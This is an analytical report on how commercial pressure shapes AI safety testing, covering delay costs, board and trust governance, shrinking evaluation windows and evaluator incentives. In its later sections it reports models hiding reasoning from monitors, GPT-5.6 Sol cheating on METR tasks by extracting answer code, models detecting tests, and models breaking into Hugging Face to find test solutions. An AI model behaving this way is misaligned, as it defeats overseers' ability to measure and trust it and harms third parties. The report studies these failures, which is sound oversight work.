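Executives may still believe that their company's future depends on the next model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to use AI to build better AI, and as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On this view, delaying one model also delays the later models that staff would have used it to build.

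### What a month's delay costs

A simple expression for the cost of delaying a release is:

Cost of delay = (r × w) + (s × R × T)

Here *r* is the extra weekly revenue the new model would bring, and *w* is the delay in weeks. *R* is the company's current weekly revenue, *s* is the share of it that moves to rivals because of the delay, and *T* is the number of weeks before those customers come back. The first part is revenue the company collects late or never, and the second is the expected loss of customers.

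Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to about $1.29 billion a week. The other numbers in the table are assumptions chosen to show a range. They are for a four-week delay, after which lost customers stay away for a year.

| Case | Extra revenue from the new model | Existing revenue lost to rivals | Late or missing new revenue | Lost customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 0.1% | $0.10bn | $0.07bn | $0.17bn |
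| Middle | 10% | 1% | $0.52bn | $0.67bn | $1.19bn |
| High | 20% | 3% | $1.03bn | $2.02bn | $3.05bn |

The expected revenue loss averages about $42 million a day in the middle case and $6 million a day in the low one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the most basic of their four levels of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Even in the low case, one day's lost revenue would cover at least ten such audits. A developer with a financial objection to outside testing is therefore much more likely to object to the length of the testing window than to the evaluator's fee.

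These figures are revenue, not profit. If half the revenue in each case would have been spent on computing to serve customers, the delay would cost about $600 million in profit in the middle case. The calculation also assumes that the successor model still arrives on its original date, so the delay shortens the new model's time on sale. It leaves out what a delay might save, such as the cost of an accident that another month of testing would have prevented.

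The effect on the share price could be larger than all of this. Before Anthropic listed, Reuters expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, if investors thought a late model meant the company was falling behind and the shares fell by 1 per cent, shareholders would lose $15 billion on paper. Employees who own shares, including people on the safety team, would bear part of that loss. Nobody has measured how investors react to a safety delay at a frontier developer, and they might approve of one that prevented a scandal.

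### Does scarcer capital slow development?

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, 2026). Investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres, according to Reuters (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). Shares fell again on 3 December, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled.

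A company that can't raise money eventually can't pay for chips, so a long enough funding shortage must slow development. OpenAI has already had some difficulty raising money. Deutscher (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that the $11 billion had come in by early November, but a month later the company was struggling to close a $20 billion round at the same valuation. At its expected rate of spending, $11 billion would last about three months. These figures imply that a long shortage would slow OpenAI, but the reports don't describe it cancelling a training run or a chip order, and its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that it would keep investing to stay at the frontier.

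The evidence that pressure for revenue increased is more direct. Brockman gave that assurance in a memo that Bloomberg saw and Constantin describes. In the same memo, he replaced weekly users with "time-discounted revenue" as the company's most important measure, so a dollar that arrives soon counts for more than one that arrives later. He also told staff to plan around six months rather than two years, except for long-term projects such as drug development. A month of extra testing takes up a sixth of a six-month plan but only a twenty-fourth of a two-year one.

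Brockman's stated reason was the upcoming stock listing, since a public company faces more scrutiny of its business figures. He might have written the same memo even if the market had been rising. Constantin's account doesn't mention any change to safety testing, so the memo is evidence of what staff now have to justify, but not that anyone cut a safety test short.

Whether impatience favours early release depends on when the rewards and costs arrive. In the two-firm model of Choi and colleagues, the main reward for going first is a larger share of the later market, while the cost of an accident comes immediately. If the firms in the worked example with a 70 per cent first-mover share gave the second period half as much weight, they would no longer be certain to race, and each would do what it expected the other to do. But an AI company's revenue usually arrives within weeks, while a court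 judgment against it can take years. A manager who cares mostly about the next six months therefore has more reason to release and less reason to worry about liability.

Some companies could raise capital easily. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their IPO price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The shares lost more than half of that gain the next day, but Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale alongside it. OpenAI, which was growing more slowly, was having trouble raising a sixth as much. Meta, which has been listed for years and has a large advertising business, was considering a record $95 billion share sale for its AI expansion, according to a headline on the news site KSL.

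Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developer intends). A company short of cash would have found this harder. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay pushed back the release by the full six weeks, the middle assumptions above would put its cost at about $1.4 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of the cash Anthropic held before it listed.

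A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. The delay is evidence against at least the strict version of that reading, but it doesn't prove that money made the company careful. Anthropic had presented itself as a safety-minded developer long before it was rich. The delay was also the company's own choice, so the company can end it.

The autumn's events fit the view that the effect of scarce funding depends on how long it lasts and whether a firm is leading or falling behind. In the short run, a company with falling prospects and fixed bills needs revenue more urgently, while a leader can still raise money and can wait if it wants to. Only a longer and wider shortage would force the whole industry to slow. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, even that would not always improve safety, because when there are only a few firms,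 having less money can also lead them to spend less on safety.

### Safety staff and the chief executive's decision

Safety staff know the model better than any other overseer but usually have the least formal power. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. The staff can write that a model isn't ready, but they can't block its release, because under the company's safety framework chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

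Internal safety teams rely less on management for technical evidence than a board does, because they run many of the tests. But they still need management to give them computing power, time in the schedule and information about the company's plans. A team can test a model only for the uses it knows about, and it may hear late that the sales department has promised the model to a large customer.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

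OpenAI's board had a much stronger formal power, which it used on 17 November 2023 to dismiss Altman. Its stated reason was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. A board that doubts what its chief executive tells it has few other ways to learn about the company.

After the board removed Altman as chief executive, employees revolted and investors put the board under heavy pressure. Four days later he agreed to return, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board's legal authority was enough to remove him, but it could not make employees stay or investors fund the company, and without them the directors would have had little left to govern.

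People still dispute what happened. An independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, led to the dismissal. The episode shows that staff and investors together could reverse a decision the board was entitled to make, but by the review's account the board was not trying to stop a dangerous release. A board with published evidence of a specific danger might have kept more of the staff on its side, although it would also have been asking them to accept a lower value for their shares.

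A safety body might do better with a power it can use without removing anyone. Dismissing a chief executive is so disruptive that directors will hesitate to do it over one disputed test. Holding back a single model for a month disrupts employees and investors much less, so they have less reason to revolt.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's current structure includes such a power. In October 2025 the company turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. A memorandum with California's attorney general also explicitly authorizes the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

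On paper, the committee can veto a launch even if the chief executive has approved it. A written agreement with a state official also gives someone outside the company a reason to notice if OpenAI ignores a veto. But the committee still needs to know that there is something to veto. Unless it has its own testers, it depends on employees' risk assessments and on executives telling it which models are coming and when. If it learns of a disputed test result two days before a launch, it can stop the launch but would struggle to rerun the test in that time.

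Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the arrangement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she says that for directors with both roles, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly dealt with this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board without a vote.

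The foundation also has a financial interest. It holds 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $325 billion at the valuation OpenAI sought in November, assuming no dilution. If halting a release cut the company's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose more than $3 billion it could otherwise give away. Its directors could sincerely believe that its charitable work justifies a faster launch. Keeping a director off the commercial board doesn't remove that conflict, because the foundation owns the shares.

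### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has shielded its executives from shareholders' votes more thoroughly. Its seven founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board through a special class of stock. The company's legal form also protects directors who put AI safety ahead of shareholder value from investor lawsuits, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch. Investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares or refuse to lend, but they can't vote out the people responsible.

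That protects management from investors, but it doesn't let the trust veto a release. The trust's clearest power is to choose four of the seven directors, who could then vote to stop a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on such a decision.

The trust may have other powers that the public can't see. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the LessWrong user loops, found a weaker right in the company's pre-listing charter. Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently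 capable model to someone else, and the trust could then presumably act through its directors. Advance notice helps an overseer, but loops's examples don't include an ordinary release.

Even the power to choose directors has limits:

- The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice of one designated director, or the removal of that director without cause, and send the question to a vote of employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, using an exemption from the usual stock exchange rules.
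- One of the trust's four seats on the board was empty in late October 2026, which left it with three of six directors. Under the charter before the listing, the chief executive could normally break a tie.
- Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

An employee vote could protect Anthropic's mission if the trustees made a bad choice. It could also repeat what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when employees backed the chief executive against the board. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has written employees' influence into its rules, so a disagreement might end in a ballot rather than a mass resignation.

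The trustees depend heavily on management for information. They advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks, so they rely on the leaders to bring them those decisions. The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. They have run or advised large institutions, but none made a career of testing AI systems. Mowshowitz calls the trust a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

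Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. A fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the move affected his work as a trustee, but if trustees can expect senior jobs at the company, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the people they oversee.

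Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both. They are probably better placed than the trustees to ask about a particular model, but Narasimhan also runs a large company, and neither can spend weeks checking a technical report.

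### What employees told Axios

More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that in November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought internal models had become too powerful to release safely. The sources described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

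Employees who knew what a release could involve feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The article has two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but they aren't a representative sample, because worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The article doesn't identify a case in which an executive overruled a safety team to meet a revenue target, and it describes both companies holding back models far more powerful than those on sale.

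An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If they do, the delay would be better evidence of restraint than one by a company with plenty of cash, because OpenAI is short of revenue. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to its training delay and said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The leaders of both companies had expressed similar worries in public. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits, which would spare OpenAI from slowing down while its rivals carried on.

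Keeping a model inside the company reduces the risk of customers misusing it, but other dangers remain. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

A company can also gain a great deal from an unreleased model by using it to build the next one, so commercial pressure doesn't end when executives decide not to sell it. The strongest power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is to halt a release, which doesn't stop employees from using a model they already have. The committee could try to oversee internal use through its authority over safety procedures, if management tells it how staff are using the model.

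## What tight release dates do to testing

A safety committee with the power to stop a launch needs test results before the launch date. If executives set the date first, testers can run only the tests that fit in the remaining time.

Three unnamed sources told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks on GPT-4o in May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. An unnamed member of the team that ran the tests gave a milder account in the Sun Journal's version of the story, saying that one week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in Futurism, said the company "didn't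 cut corners on our safety process".

Eleven months later the *Financial Times* reported that this had become normal at OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarizes the report as a drop in testing time from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares six months for GPT-4 with less than a week for some newer models. In July 2026, some testers told the news site Axios that they were getting days, down from weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

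### Known testing windows

Developers and evaluators sometimes publish how long a test took. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these statements from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a new model. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The table combines miclchen's list with the press reports and what OpenAI has published about GPT-5.6. UK AISI and US CAISI are the British and American government testing institutes, and SecureBio is an outside evaluator of biological risks.

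| Model and release date | Tester or type of test | Testing window | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruited from about 7 months before release; length of access unknown | Developer |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Safety testers | 6 months | Press report |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2½ months, inferred from dates | Developer |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's catastrophic-risk tests | 1 week | Unnamed sources |
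| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Evaluator |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Developer |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Evaluator |
| OpenAI models in the April 2025 report | Safety testers | Days, sometimes less than a week | Unnamed sources |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | Developer, evaluator |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, access 4 weeks before release | Evaluator |
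| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before release | Developer |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Evaluator |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Developer |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Developer |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week | Developer |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Developer |
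| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | OpenAI's tests of its safeguards | "Multiple weeks", then a limited preview | Developer |
| Unspecified models, July 2026 | Outside testers | Days instead of weeks, in some cases | Mostly unnamed testers |

Reported testing time fell from six months to a few days partly because the figures measure different things. OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 seven months before its release but didn't say how long any of them had with the model. Most of the later figures count one evaluator's time with one or two versions. Both kinds of figure exist for GPT-4o. The catastrophic-risk tests took a week, while outside experts began trying to provoke harmful behaviour in early March and continued for about six weeks after the launch.

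The later figures don't show a steady decline either. METR had about a week with each of three models up to February 2025, then two or three weeks with each of the next three releases in the table. It had three weeks with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, when the *Financial Times* described windows of a few days, so the time seems to have depended on who was testing. Three weeks is 15 working days, which may explain why OpenAI and METR gave different figures. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models, however, fell from about a week to three working days. Many developers don't publish their testing windows, which could be longer or shorter.

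The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate time to test for most serious risks. Among the single-evaluator windows in the table, only the one for GPT-5 comes close. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks (20 business days) before release and spent three weeks testing it.

GPT-5.6 is the best recent counterexample. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards, then gave the model to a small group of partners before general release. It started with the partners at the US government's request, according to an OpenAI statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer behaves under market pressure alone.

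### What a short window leaves out

Some abilities show up only occasionally, so testers need many runs to find them. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 system card that UK AISI gave the model ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, and the model completed it once. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. If the model's true success rate is 1 in 10, a tester who runs ten attempts would miss the ability 35 per cent of the time, and a tester with time for only three would miss it 73 per cent of the time.

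Longer runs also reveal more about what a model can do. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, solved 24.9 per cent of the tasks in ExploitGym, a hacking test, when it had two hours for each, and 33.7 per cent when it had six. An evaluator short of time would be tempted to set the two-hour limit.

Testers also need time to follow up odd results. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon came out at about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.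 METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. METR doesn't blame a lack of time for this. Another month with the same flawed tasks would have changed little, but it might have been enough to rebuild the tasks and run them again.

Apollo Research got its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and had even less time to test it. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment.

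Independent replication is probably the easiest thing to drop. Axios reports that outside testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on use, so a team that wants to repeat another team's surprising result has to compete for the same allowance. In practice, each group runs its own tests. US CAISI experts who probed GPT-5.5 by hand saw only a marginal improvement over an earlier OpenAI model, while the security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.5 significantly helped novice and moderately skilled hackers. Both may be right, since they measured different things, but the two groups would have to try each other's tests to find out.

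Fixes made in response to testing need to be tested too. UK AISI took six hours to develop a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single method of getting past the safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, so a short test by skilled people can find a serious flaw. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it sent back had a configuration problem, and UK AISI could not verify that the final ones worked. OpenAI doesn't say that the launch date prevented another try. Its other outside testers found that the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified in their own campaigns. That is reassuring about those attacks, but it doesn't show how long a new attempt by UK AISI would have taken.

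### A rushed test and the decision to wait

It seems to follow that a rushed test catches fewer unsafe models and that a developer has less reason to wait for it. This is an inference, because none of these reports measures how the length of a test affects the share of unsafe models it catches.

In the single-firm example from Choi and colleagues' model, with a 10 per cent risk and a liability of 10, releasing at once is worth 0.80 to the firm. Suppose a full test catches 95 per cent of unsafe systems, but cutting the number of runs and skipping the retest lowers this to 80 per cent. If the delay is the same either way, the value of testing first falls from 0.85 to 0.70, so the firm releases at once instead.

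But a shorter test usually means a shorter delay. If the weaker test takes only a quarter of the first period, it is worth about 1.38 to the firm, more than either alternative. The firm would run the short test and accept a 2 per cent chance of an accident, instead of 0.5 per cent with the full test. The full test would reduce its expected liability by another 0.15 but cost it 0.68 in lost profit. Its safety staff would then be asking for extra weeks of testing that will probably find nothing, which is hard to defend in a meeting about a launch.

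### Evidence from drug approvals and protein structures

American drug regulation offers a rare chance to compare decisions made under a deadline with others. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has aimed to decide on applications by set dates. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals then bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs that it approved at other times:

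| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer drops a dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs run into such trouble. FDA staff also disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the direction of the effect. The drugs approved late in the process may have been harder cases, in which reviewers used all the time they had because the evidence was ambiguous. The comparison can't fully separate that possibility from the effect of haste. If the deadlines did cause some of the harm, they did so even though drug companies didn't run the agency and it had the legal power to reject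 a drug. An AI evaluator with the same independence could presumably make the same mistakes if it had too little time.

Unlike the FDA's deadlines, which came from a law, an AI developer's come mostly from its rivals. Hill and Stein (2025) studied pressure from rivals among biologists in *Race to the Bottom*. Biologists who work out a protein's shape deposit it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which gives every structure objective quality scores. The first team to publish gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how important its structure would be. The structures predicted to be most important attracted more competing teams, which finished them faster and at lower quality.

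Hill and Stein found that the link between a protein's importance and low quality was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. This suggests that racing caused at least part of the link, though important proteins might also be harder to work on. They estimate that improving the low-quality structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

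This is the better match for AI, but the product suffered, not a safety test. The archive also scores every structure, so anyone can see which teams rushed. A system card has no equivalent score, so outsiders may not notice a hurried evaluation.

### Models that help to test themselves

Developers can save time by having AI models do work that staff used to do. In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card of February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with hidden aims could, in principle, have tampered with its own evaluation. Anthropic warned that as development speeds up, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

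Anthropic didn't think the risk was significant this time. It believed that its usual training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent aims of its own, and it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6. The lack of evidence is a partly circular reason, since a model that had corrupted the tests might also have left no evidence. The belief about training doesn't depend on those tests, and a separate internal team reviewed and criticised the reports on the model's abilities. There is no sign that Opus 4.6 tampered with anything, and the more likely danger is an ordinary bug that neither the model nor a hurried employee noticed.

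In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critic objects that most of the card is "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision, while outside testers get only days. According to hugobowne's summary in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 as a grader and transcript reviewer for the later, more capable Claude Mythos Preview. An older model has less opportunity to protect itself than a model that grades its own work, but two models from the same company probably miss some of the same problems.

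OpenAI relies on automatic checking as well. To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave, it had the model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations, then labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 replies in every 100,000 would break its harassment policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cautions that such labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour. If the labelling system wrongly flagged just 5 acceptable replies in 100,000, more than half of those 8.6 would be mistakes. Human checking is hardest to replace for the most serious failures, because they are usually rare too.

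### More tests per day

Developers reply that automation lets them do more testing in less time. OpenAI answered the April 2025 criticism by pointing to its automated tools and tests on near-final models. It claimed that GPT-5.6 had its most extensive evaluation period yet, with human testers and about 700,000 chip-hours of automated attacks on the safeguards.

A single chip would need 80 years to do that search, but 10,000 chips could finish it in about three days. For problems that a computer can both look for and recognise, the length of the testing window no longer limits a developer much. Outside evaluators have also found automation useful. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that when METR tested GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming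 on purpose.

Extra computing helps much less when the test is inadequate. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100 per cent on Cybench, one of Anthropic's hacking tests, and Anthropic concluded that its existing hacking tests could no longer track progress. The model had also passed most of the automated thresholds for judging whether it could replace a junior researcher, so Anthropic relied on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it might with a very good set of tools.

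Harder tests take time and money to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Buying one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so the flaws for a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million.

Models are also getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 showed clear signs of this in 22.1 per cent of samples, up from 17.3 per cent for a version of GPT-5.4. More test runs make a result more precise, but they don't correct the error introduced if the model behaves differently when tested.

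The gains from automation also go mostly to the developer, which owns the chips. An evaluator with a shared, capped connection can't run 700,000 chip-hours of testing. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the research institute IAPS, argues that outside evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous tests. So automation can let a developer test more thoroughly in the same number of days, while the people who are supposed to check its work fall further behind. A good trial of the developers' reply would give the same model to two teams, one with a week and heavy automation and the other with a month and more people, and count the serious faults each team found.

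### Testing the final model can be too late

OpenAI reported in its system card of 9 July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out attacks on well-defended targets from start to finish by itself. Twelve days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an internal test of their hacking ability, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests so that it could measure the most they could do. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

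The breach doesn't prove the system card wrong, because it involved a more capable prototype as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Hugging Face may not be what OpenAI meant by a well-defended target. But OpenAI concluded that abilities it had considered theoretical apply in the real world.

OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so the prototype had no launch date or testing window. Even an excellent evaluation of every product OpenAI sold would not have covered it. There is no sign that a rushed launch caused the incident. The incident instead supports the criticism that the industry tests models at the wrong moment.

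METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had made this case 18 months earlier. Safety tests on cars and toys come before sale because the danger is mainly to the buyer. But a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while still inside the company, since thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue aims that nobody gave it. After the breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, put the point more strongly: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, forecasting those abilities before training, and putting more effort into security and monitoring.

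METR wants developers to keep testing before release and considers those tests probably necessary. Most criminals will only get access to a model after its release, and the safeguards that customers face are hard to test before they exist. Others have suggested spreading the tests out. UK AISI proposes testing when a model beats the previous best during training, when a developer adds a major tool, and when someone outside the company finds a way to get better performance from existing models. Apollo Research wants outsiders to review the training run itself, partly because developers have little commercial reason to build expertise in detecting models that scheme.

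Earlier testing would also face commercial pressure, possibly more of it. OpenAI's researchers were already using GPT-5.6 heavily during internal testing, with more than twice the daily output per researcher of GPT-5.5 at its peak. Requiring evaluators to finish before staff can start using a model would slow the company's research as well as its sales. OpenAI has shown that it will accept some delay, at least after an accident, since it tightened the controls on its systems after the breach and said that this would slow research.

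Testing earlier also means running dangerous models sooner, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter isolation and better monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid its misbehaviour fairly openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. But METR also raised the question of whether a next model that behaved much better would really be better, or would have learned in training not to get caught. No test of a finished model, however long, can settle this. An evaluator would have to see what happened during training and how staff have used the model since. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes examining both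 a developer's internal incidents and whether its training might be suppressing evidence of something worse.

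## What happens when the developer chooses and pays its evaluator

METR can study a developer's internal incidents only while the developer gives it access. Any evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to keep the developer's goodwill, and a harsh report on the current model may reduce it. The problem is much older than AI, and economists have measured it among pollution auditors, car inspectors and credit-rating agencies.

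### The repeat-business problem

Leniency rarely requires an outright lie. An evaluator can leave out a test that looks likely to go badly, or describe a serious finding as a moderate one. This is in its financial interest when:

d × V > q × P

Here *d* is how much a strict report lowers the evaluator's chance of renewal, *V* is the value of the future work, *q* is the chance that someone catches a lenient evaluator, and *P* is the penalty for being caught.

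Suppose an evaluator makes $150,000 on each evaluation after costs and hopes for twelve more from the same developer, worth $1.8 million in total. A strict report would lower its chance of getting that work from 90 to 60 per cent, an average loss of $540,000. A lenient report would have a 5 per cent chance of being exposed as lenient, which would cost the evaluator $5 million in lost clients and legal bills, or $250,000 on average. The evaluator would therefore be $290,000 better off, on average, if it were lenient.

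The evaluator would be better off reporting honestly if the chance of discovery rose above 10.8 per cent, or if a strict report lowered the chance of renewal by less than about 14 percentage points. Raising the penalty would also work, but only up to a point, because a small evaluator can't lose more than it owns.

The developer's choices can produce lenient reports even if every evaluator is honest. For example, five of ten honest evaluators might find a serious problem in 30 per cent of models, and the other five in 10 per cent, because they use different methods. If the developer replaces its evaluator at random after each bad report, the less demanding five will end up doing three-quarters of the tests. The share of models with a reported problem then falls from 20 to 15 per cent, even though no evaluator has changed a finding.

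An evaluator that refuses fees can still have a financial reason to be lenient, because it needs access. Suppose a nonprofit evaluator would raise $3 million less a year in donations if it lost access to one developer's unreleased models. Over three years, that access is worth $9 million. A strict report that lowered the chance of renewal by only 5 percentage points would cost the nonprofit $450,000 on average, more than the $250,000 expected penalty in the first case. But donors who value independence might punish leniency more severely. If exposure would cost the nonprofit $10 million, leniency would have an expected cost of $500,000, more than the $450,000 it would save.

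An unpaid evaluator may also have a sincere reason to be lenient. If its staff think next year's model will be the dangerous one, they may soften this year's report so that they can still test that model.

The weakest assumption in these examples is that developers drop strict evaluators. Dropping one can look like an admission of guilt, and few groups could take over the work. After METR's unflattering report on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, OpenAI still included METR among four embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). One case can't show how developers usually behave, but it suggests that *d* can be small for a well-known evaluator under close public attention. A little-known firm that depends on one client has less protection against being dropped.

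### Pollution audits in Gujarat

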